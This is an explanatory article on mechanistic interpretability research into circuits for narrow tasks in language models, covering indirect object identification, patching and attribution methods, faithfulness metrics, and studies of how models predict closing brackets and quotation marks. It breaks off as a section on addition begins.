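# Circuits for Single Tasks in Large Language Models, and How Much of the Model They Explain

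## What is a circuit, and how is one found for a narrow task?

In research on language models, a circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers propose carries out a given task. The tasks are small, such as choosing between "is" and "are" or ending a sentence with the right name. This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the computations inside a neural network as steps a person can follow. Training, rather than a programmer, produces these steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, so researchers have to work them out afterwards from the numbers.

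### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, its probability is e^d times as large. To produce longer text, the model adds a token to the text and runs again.

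The models in circuit research are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. This vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

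where r is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP block adds.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this involves two separable operations, one that determines which tokens the head takes information from and another that determines what it copies from them. An MLP block works on each token position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons (typically four times the stream's dimension), applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits.

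Since every part only adds to the stream, it can directly influence any later part, even one many layers on. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are components, which are single attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that could read its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, has 156 components, since each of its twelve layers has twelve heads and one MLP block. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in its graph, treating a head's separate inputs as separate edges. A circuit is a piece of this graph that connects the input to the logits.

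### What makes a task narrow

The most studied task is indirect object identification. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the right next token is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. The set of prompts on which researchers find and test a circuit is called the task distribution. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

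These choices make circuit finding workable, but they also exclude most of what the model does. The logit difference measures only which of two names the model scores higher, so it misses how the model predicts that a name should come next at all. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. When Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took the same model's most likely token as its answer on their own version of the task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, it was right 92% of the time. Researchers openly pick the task for its convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists the one-token answer, the easy scoring and the controlled variation of the template among the task's attractions.

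Researchers study other narrow tasks in the same way, but with a different metric. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", many endings are correct, so Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above 41 and subtract the probabilities of the rest.

Each prompt is paired with a corrupted prompt that is as similar as possible but calls for a different answer, or for none in particular. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" is paired with "The key on the cabinet", which flips the model's preference from "are" to "is". As Mueller and colleagues point out, the choice of corrupted prompt largely determines what the task is. If the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random name, the experiment shows how the model favours the correct name over a random one, but not how it comes to output a name in the first place.

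### Ablating and patching

Once the prompts and metric are chosen, the next step is to intervene on the model and measure how the metric changes. Ablation replaces a part's output with a fixed value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which is simple but somewhat crude. Later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, and the head may never output zero in normal use, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

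They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. An average over ordinary task prompts would preserve the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the clue the model uses. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template, to remove that clue while preserving the grammar.

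Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on the matched prompt. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, stores the outputs, and then runs the clean prompt with one stored output swapped in. Suppose the corrupted version of the Mary-and-John sentence has "Sally" in place of the second "John", and swapping in one head's output lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2. That head carries some of the information the model uses to distinguish the prompts. The swapped-in values are ones the model really produces. The researcher can also patch a single edge, changing what one later component receives from the head and leaving the head's other connections alone.

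### Estimating the effect with gradients

Patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes a separate run for each of the 32,491 edges, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated the experiments with an algorithm called ACDC, but the algorithm still has to carry them out. Edge attribution patching, which got its name in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates their outcome instead. For an edge from component u to component v the estimate is

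change in the metric ≈ (z′ − z) · g

where z is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v. The gradient gives the slope, how fast the metric changes when that input changes a little, and the formula extends the slope in a straight line over the whole distance from z to z′. Two forward runs and one backward pass yield the scores of all edges together.

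A linear estimate is unreliable when the metric is nonlinear in the activation. Suppose a metric rises one-for-one with an activation z until z reaches 1 and then stays level, and z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Real patching lowers the metric by 1. But the slope at z = 3 is zero, so the method estimates no effect and would discard an edge that matters. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still lists this as a known failure of the method.

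Hanna and colleagues fixed it with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the slope over several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the example, five evenly spaced points lie at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate becomes −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More points would bring it closer to −1. The full method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), creates the intermediate points by blending the token embeddings of the two prompts, and the team found that five steps were enough in practice.

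### Choosing a circuit and testing it

Once every edge has a score, the simplest rule is to keep the highest-scoring ones. The number to keep is a judgement. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, while *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used the smallest circuit that reached 80%.

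Some edges push the model away from the right answer and so have negative scores. Ranking edges by absolute score keeps them, as a faithful description of the model should. Ranking by positive score drops them and gives a circuit that may do the task better than the model does. Scores of opposite sign can also cancel when an edge's scores are combined across token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) compared a method that allows this cancellation with one that doesn't, using the indirect object task. The two methods' lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made by the same method from different samples of prompts differed in only 3.9%.

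The test is to run the model on new prompts with everything outside the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is the general word for how closely the circuit then reproduces what the full model does, and authors measure it in several ways. The most common normalised version comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

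Here m is the average of the metric, and m(nothing) is its value with every part ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 3.1. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.6 / 3.0, or about 0.87. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model's average logit difference.

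The score of 0.87 describes only the gap between two candidate answers on one set of prompts, so it doesn't mean that the circuit explains 87% of the model. A circuit could score 0.87 and still rank an unrelated word far above both names. The score doesn't measure the circuit's size either, since the whole model would score 1. Because the score is an average, the circuit may overshoot on some prompts and fail on others.

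The score also depends on the baseline. If the ablation pastes in activations from prompts with the opposite answer, m(nothing) might be about −3.5 instead of 0.5. A circuit with the same 3.1 would then score 6.6 / 7.0, or 0.94.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), reports a public comparison of circuit-finding methods on the MIB benchmark. The best entry for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small had a faithfulness of 2.43, averaged over circuit sizes, so some of its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly, relative to the baseline, as the full model did. A high score is good if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task. But if the aim is to describe what the model does, a score of 2.43 is as much a failure as a low one, so MIB also measures the average distance from 1 in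 either direction.

The gradient methods do well on this second measure, though unevenly. For the indirect object task in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Arad and colleagues report a distance of 0.72 for randomly scored edges, 0.15 for plain edge attribution patching and 0.02 for the version with integrated gradients. On hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the plain version did slightly better, with a distance of 0.18 against 0.22 for integrated gradients. Real patching sometimes does better than both. In Hanna and colleagues' tests of the indirect object task on GPT-2 small, circuits from gradient scores levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

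Running the circuit with the rest of the model ablated tests sufficiency, or whether the circuit can do the task alone. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest running tests necessity, or whether the model fails without the circuit. Researchers can score this second test with the same formula, with 0 as the ideal. They disagree about what passing such tests establishes about the model.

### The founding example

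In 2022, before the gradient methods existed, Wang and colleagues published the circuit that set the pattern for later work, having found it largely by hand. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still calls it a landmark. The circuit consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

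The team started at the logits and worked backwards. They patched each head's output only along its direct route to the logits, a technique they called path patching, and found a handful of late heads with large effects. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads attend to the same name but lower its score. The team speculated that these heads make the model less confident when it is wrong.

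Patching the name movers' inputs to find what steers them towards "Mary" led to four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on two kinds of heads that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous token heads have already recorded, at the word after the first "John", which word came before it, and the induction heads match the second "John" to that record.

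The seventh class, backup name mover heads, was unexpected. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads.

Wang and colleagues set their circuit three tests:

- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model. Its logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it reached 87%. This is a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted, and only by coincidence does it match the 0.87 worked out above.
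- Completeness asks whether anything is missing. If the researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike. They did when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class. A search for the worst possible set, however, opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.
- Minimality asks whether anything is superfluous. For each head there should be some set of other heads such that, with that set already gone, removing the head makes a clear difference. Every head passed, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

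The circuit failed the middle test, as the authors acknowledged. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's. The simpler circuit would have been the better one by faithfulness alone, but it leaves out heads that the fuller analysis had shown to matter.

The count of 26 heads excludes the MLP blocks, all twelve of which stayed intact in these tests. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The paper describes how attention heads route the names but leaves open what the MLP blocks contribute.

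Still, the account could be tested. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect.

### What a circuit can be made of

Heads and MLP blocks are one choice of unit among several. In the earliest circuit research, on image-recognition networks, the nodes were features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one recognisable property of the input. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), later work widened the term "circuit" to cover connections between whole components. Components have the advantage of being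 few. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined models with two to four billion parameters. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components, compared with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, the next finer unit.

Features are harder to find, because the model doesn't come with a list of them. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find them. These auxiliary networks rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus an error term for whatever the sum misses. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, fewer than 100 nodes of this kind accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

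Arora and colleagues showed that this comparison, which had seemed to settle the matter in favour of features, depended on where the neurons were counted. Earlier work had used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after the projection back into the residual stream. Counting the neurons inside the block, before that projection, gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better scoring method as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on the agreement task. A circuit's size therefore means little unless the unit is specified, including which of these two meanings of "neuron" is used.

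Researchers can also divide up the weights instead of the activations. They split a weight matrix into parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices that sum to the original.

Researchers look for circuits made of units smaller than whole components because of superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, which makes parts serve several purposes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it in a tiny network that has to compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. If there are no more features than dimensions, their directions can be at right angles, and reading one never picks up another. With more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for the same network. For example, three features can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active,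 at strength 1, a reading along B gives −0.5. The network's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, so A is recovered without interference. If A and B are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors are uncommon when features rarely occur together, and most properties of text are rare. But because features share parts of the model, ablating one head or neuron also disturbs features unrelated to the task.

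An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt that shows how strongly each active unit influenced later units and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build theirs from features. They train a substitute for the MLP blocks, with sparsely active features that approximate what the blocks write into the residual stream, and add error nodes for what the approximation misses on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so every connection is linear, and the strength of an edge is the source feature's activation times the weight that links it to its target. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model continues with "DAG". The graph runs from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to features that promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of edges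 even for a short prompt, so the team prunes it, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows which information moved from one token to another but not why the heads moved it. Anthropic (2025) published an extension in July that also breaks down the attention computations.

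## How does a language model predict a closing bracket or quotation mark?

Programmers match closing brackets to opening ones with a stack, so researchers can look for each step of that procedure inside a model. Researchers who traced how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object had no standard procedure to compare it with.

### The textbook solution

A stack is a list in which a program adds and removes items at one end only, the top. The program reads the text from left to right. At an opening bracket it adds that bracket to the top of the stack, and at a closing bracket it removes the top item. The next closing bracket must always match whatever is on top. For the string ([{}]) the steps are:

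| Token read | Stack afterwards | Depth | Closing bracket that would fit next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 1 | ) |
| [ | ( [ | 2 | ] |
| { | ( [ { | 3 | } |
| } | ( [ | 2 | ] |
| ] | ( | 1 | ) |
| ) | empty | 0 | none |

When a text contains only one kind of bracket, a program can match brackets by tracking the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. It adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. With several kinds, the depth isn't enough to determine which closing bracket is needed. The depth is 2 after both "([" and "((", but the next closing bracket must be "]" after "([" and ")" after "((". Quotation marks are easier than either case because quoted strings in code normally don't nest, so the program only has to store which mark opened the current string.

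A transformer processes all the tokens at once in each layer, and it has a fixed number of layers. It has no stack, and it doesn't update a memory token by token. It can still reach the right answer, for instance with an attention head that focuses on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found this solution in very small transformers, with two layers and one head in each, that they trained only on nested brackets. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head gave about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, with up to 40 kinds of bracket, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point.

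Depth was present in these models too. Sharma and colleagues could read it from the residual stream with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from the activations. Removing the directions the probe relied on had almost no effect on accuracy, though further experiments suggested that they play some part in directing the head's attention. By contrast, Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, found that removing the depth direction reduced accuracy to nearly zero for languages in which keeping count is enough. The two results are compatible if models rely on the count when it determines the next token, since with 20 kinds of bracket the count doesn't determine which kind to close.

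Both teams trained their models on brackets alone. A language model learns brackets as a tiny part of learning to continue text, so we have less reason to expect it to learn such a clean solution.

### Many contributions, few of them reliable

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) observed in *Failure by Interference* that models which write useful programs still miscount parentheses. They tested seven ordinary, dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt has a comment such as "#print the string 819" followed by the unfinished line "print(819", which needs one closing parenthesis. Three more templates wrap the number in further function calls, so that they need two, three or four closing parentheses. For example, "print(str(819" needs two. In all seven models, each run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token, so the model must choose among four tokens. Because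 all the brackets are round, the model only needs to count how many are still open.

Every model was right at least 99% of the time with one or two parentheses. The table gives the results for three and four. It also gives the number of heads and MLP neurons that Rai and colleagues found to favour the right token on at least 70% of the prompts in one sub-task or in several.

| Model | Accuracy, three | Accuracy, four | Heads: one sub-task | Heads: two or more | Neurons: one sub-task | Neurons: two or more |
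|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

To get these counts, the team took what each head or neuron adds to the residual stream at the last token and multiplied it by the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the head or neuron's direct contribution to every token's logit, but not its effects through later layers. A head or neuron counted as right on a prompt if it raised the logit of the correct run of parentheses at least as much as those of the other three.

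Success on one sub-task is weak evidence that a head counts parentheses, because a head that always favours ")" scores 100% on the one-parenthesis prompts and zero on the rest. Rai and colleagues therefore credit a head or neuron with a "sound mechanism" only if it passes on more than one sub-task, and very few do. In CodeLlama, seven of 1,024 heads qualify, and only one, head 0 in layer 30, passes on all four sub-tasks.

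That head is right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averages 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The comparison slightly favors the head, because it only has to rank the right token above three others, while the model chooses from its whole vocabulary. The head also depends on earlier layers for the information it passes on, so it is only the last step of a mechanism. Even so, the head is right on some prompts where the full model is wrong.

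The neurons show why so many parts are unreliable. A neuron always writes along the same direction in the residual stream, and only the size and sign of its multiplier change with the prompt, so the direction fixes which tokens rise together. For neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama, a positive multiplier raises both ")))" and "))))" and lowers ")". On four-parenthesis prompts the multiplier averages 1.29, which raises the correct "))))" but also raises ")))". On one-parenthesis prompts it averages −1.04, which raises the correct ")". The neuron is right on these two sub-tasks. Rai and colleagues argue that no neuron can be right on more than two sub-tasks, because its multiplier has only two signs.

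They call it "noisy promotion" when a head or neuron promotes wrong tokens along with the right one, and they found that heads generally do this too. They counted a token as promoted if its logit in the output of one head or neuron was at least half the highest logit there. A few heads and neurons promoted a given token on most prompts where it was correct, but none of them reliably avoided promoting it on prompts where another token was correct.

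If the final logits are roughly a sum of such contributions, a model can predict the wrong token even when some of its heads favor the correct one. Suppose the correct token is "))))", and the reliable heads add 3 to its logit and 1 to the logit of ")))", while the rest of the model adds 2 and 5, respectively. The totals are 5 and 6, so the model predicts ")))". Doubling the output of the reliable heads changes the totals to 8 and 7, and the model predicts "))))".

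Rai and colleagues did this in the real models, with a method they named RASTEER. They ranked the heads by the number of sub-tasks each one handled, then by how accurately it promoted tokens, and multiplied the output of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the hardest. Amplifying neurons did little, particularly in the smaller models. Amplifying 20 heads had small side effects on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Scores changed by less than a percentage point in CodeLlama and Pythia, and rose from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama2.

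These gains are good evidence that the failing models already had the information they needed, but weaker evidence about why they failed. The paper attributes the failures to faulty mechanisms overshadowing sound ones, though one could equally describe the same sum of contributions by saying the sound ones are too weak. The team also chose the heads using the same templates it tested them on, with different numbers filled in, and it acknowledges that synthetic prompts may exaggerate the effect.

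The method had mixed success on arithmetic. On problems with two numbers, amplifying 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% in multiplication, the largest gain, and from 25.4% to 31.7% in addition. Llama3-8b, which already solved 82.3% of additions, gained two percentage points. GPT-2 XL's accuracy stayed at zero in addition and subtraction.

Amplifying a head that matters for the task can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten best heads brought accuracy with four parentheses to about 100%. Also amplifying five heads that activation patching had identified as important reduced it to 4%. These five act at earlier tokens, so they can't affect the output directly. They pass information to later heads, which may depend on receiving it at its usual strength.

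### A stack spread over the layers

The logit lens doesn't show how information about open brackets reaches the heads that use it. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) traced this path in Pythia-1B, a smaller relative of one of the seven models. They needed a bracket circuit to compare a component's importance with how tightly training constrains its weights. Their prompts consist of the word "Brackets:" and a long string of nested brackets of two or four kinds.

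Pythia-1B does the task only moderately well. With four kinds of bracket, its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the places where the string continues with a closing bracket. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which it predicted in 31% of cases, and a new opening bracket would have been legal at 89% of these places. It chose the wrong closing bracket only 6% of the time. When its choice was limited to the four closing brackets, it was right in 86% of cases.

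The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, with eight heads and one MLP block each, or 144 components. Ji and colleagues first zero-ablated each component in turn. Starting from an ablated model, they then put components back one at a time until 80% of the original logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one had returned. With attention patterns, probes and path patching they assigned roles to 26 components, in five stages:

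1. The MLP block and all eight heads of layer 0 encode the current token, including which kind of bracket it is and whether it opens or closes.
2. The MLP blocks of layers 1 to 5, with three heads in layers 1 and 2, update a record of the brackets still open.
3. Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read out which kind of bracket needs closing.
4. The MLP block of layer 11 turns that kind into a higher logit for the matching closing bracket.
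5. The MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15 adjust the final prediction.

This is close to the textbook procedure. The stages overlap, though, because one of the heads in the third stage comes three layers after the MLP block that makes up the fourth. The last three blocks also mostly work against the correct answer. When the team removed the part of the output of any one of these blocks that affects the choice of closing bracket, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

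The record in the second stage has the form of a stack. Ji and colleagues described it as a sum of vectors, one for every occupied place in the stack and one for the kind of bracket in that place. For "([" the sum has four terms:

(place 1 is occupied) + (place 1 holds a round bracket) + (place 2 is occupied) + (place 2 holds a square bracket)

With six places and four kinds of bracket, these vectors span 24 dimensions of the residual stream. The team removed the fitted stack dimensions from the outputs of the eight second-stage components and ran the model on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. (The 59.5% figure comes from different strings.) Removing randomly chosen subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, which shows that the model depends on these directions in particular.

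When the team restricted the outputs of 24 components to the directions it had interpreted, which represent the token, the stack, the position in the string and the answer, the model kept 76.3% of its normal logit difference. About a quarter of the difference therefore depends on something the team has not yet interpreted. The model's representation of the stack is also imprecise. A probe on the layer 5 activations identified the bracket in the bottom place of the stack 79% of the time but the one in the fourth place only 50% of the time, where guessing among four kinds would give about 25%.

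The way the team screened for candidates also affects which components are in the circuit. Zero-ablating all eight heads of layer 0 halved the logit difference, from 3.56 to 1.78, but replacing their outputs with the average output at each position lowered it by only 0.14. On these strings, then, the heads mostly supply a constant background, which makes zero ablation misleading. They do more on natural text containing brackets, where the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 12.8%. Ji and colleagues did not look for a circuit on natural text.

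The heads' roles also changed during training. The team tracked three heads in layer 7 across 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, using strings with two kinds of bracket. After 1,000 steps, ablating head 4 reduced the logit difference. By the end of training, ablating it slightly increased the difference, and head 2 had become the useful one.

### A counter in a model trained to have few connections

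Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks for them, each with two possible answers.

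The circuits are made of much smaller pieces than heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point at which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave each node an on-off switch and trained the switches to minimise the sum

loss on the task + penalty × number of nodes left on

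Pruning switches off nodes to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It switches off a node by replacing its activation with the node's average over the training text, a method called mean ablation.

Averaging over general text makes this a more demanding test than patching between paired prompts. If both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, patching can't detect the parts that copy the name, because those parts give the same output on both. The average erases the name, so the circuit has to include those parts.

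The simplest result is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The prompt contains a string that begins with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the model has to end it with the same kind. The circuit works in two steps:

- In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark and so detects that a string has begun. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
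- In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to determine what to copy from it. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The text in between barely interferes because it receives so little attention. Suppose the attention score is 8 at the quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The softmax then gives the mark e^8 / (e^8 + 20), or about 99%, of the attention. The last token therefore receives almost only the value that marks the string as single- or double-quoted.

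OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), reports that these connections are sufficient and necessary for the task. Even in this model, though, the two neurons and two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

The second circuit predicts whether a Python list ends with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. In its final form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges. An attention channel in layer 2 is active at every opening square bracket. Its head attends almost equally to all tokens so far, so it outputs the channel's average over the context, which serves as the measure of depth. A head in layer 4 converts this measure into a choice between one bracket and two. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that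 absorbs the attention when no token has a high score. When the depth signal is weak, the sink absorbs nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. A strong signal shifts attention to the tokens, and the head then raises the logit of the double closing bracket.

A textbook counter adds up brackets, while this circuit averages them. The difference leads to a prediction that Gao and colleagues could test. Suppose the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head switches at 0.07:

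| Tokens so far | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | one bracket | one bracket |
| 20 | 2 | 0.10 | two brackets | two brackets |
| 40 | 2 | 0.05 | one bracket | two brackets |

Averaging dilutes the signal in a long list, so the circuit should close a long nested list with too few brackets. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake, and its errors follow the strength of the averaged signal. The team also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average and produce one closing bracket too many, and it did. The first result is stronger evidence of averaging, because the length of the list would not affect a model that counted brackets properly. The stray bracket would also cause an error in a proper counter that didn't recognise comments.

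Dense models of similar capability fail on long lists too. This suggests that they also average over the context, and Gao and colleagues take it as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. It falls short of showing that the dense models contain the same circuit. They might lose track in long lists for some other reason, and the three circuits that the team worked out by hand all came from sparse models. (It also made a first attempt to link the two kinds of model.)

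The circuit has only seven nodes partly because the researchers removed parts they judged redundant and rescaled two others to compensate. Their description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them. They say they are confident about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about this one. In early experiments, they also tried a stricter test, which gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values from random pieces of text instead of a constant average, and found it much harder to pass.

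The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. The team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

### Why the accounts differ

The three teams report many unreliable contributions, a stack built up over several layers, and a simple counter. Each method makes the kind of answer it produced more likely. Rai and colleagues listed every head and neuron that directly raises the right token, which was bound to give a long list. Ji and colleagues fitted directions in the shape of a stack, and their random control shows that the model needs those directions, but not that a stack describes them best. Pruning removes whatever the task can do without, so backup parts and parts that work against the answer tend to disappear. The result also depends on the choice of unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*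 (2026) has 158 parameter subcomponents in its graph for predicting one closing angle bracket.

The first two accounts are easy to combine, since one covers the end of the computation and the other covers all of it. The CodeLlama head that attends to an unclosed function call does a similar job to the third-stage heads in Pythia-1B. The late MLP blocks in Pythia-1B that lower the right answer's score cause the kind of interference that Rai and colleagues describe.

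Even within one model, the choice of method affects which heads are found. Rai and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with one from activation patching. Depending on the model, between 20% and 100% of the few heads that were enough to fix the errors also appeared among the top 60 in the patching ranking. In Pythia-6.9b, each method found four heads that the other did not, and amplifying either set of four brought accuracy to about 100%. More than one small group of heads can evidently fix the errors in that model, so finding one group doesn't rule out others.

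The tasks also differ. A count is enough for round parentheses, and Gao and colleagues' task only required distinguishing a flat list from a nested one. The strings given to Pythia-1B mix several kinds of bracket, which a count alone can't handle, so a pure counter would be surprising there.

Model size alone explains little about accuracy. The four GPT-2 models share their training data and tokens, but their accuracy with three parentheses is 49%, 93%, 88% and 0%, from smallest to largest. However, larger models generally needed fewer amplified heads to correct their errors.

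Training has the clearest effect, because Gao and colleagues measured it with the method held constant. They took a sparse and a dense model that predict text equally well and pruned both to the same loss on the same tasks. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. Training data also seems to matter. In the tiny transformers trained only on brackets, about 98% or more of a head's attention went to the matching opening bracket. In Pythia-1B, which was trained on general text and code, the late head that Ji and colleagues examined most closely put 18% of its attention on that bracket on average.

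## How does a language model complete an addition?

Addition, like bracket matching, has a textbook procedure that researchers can look for inside a model. Schoolchildren learn to add digit by digit from right to left. For 36 + 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The method works for numbers of any length and needs only a memorised table of one-digit sums.

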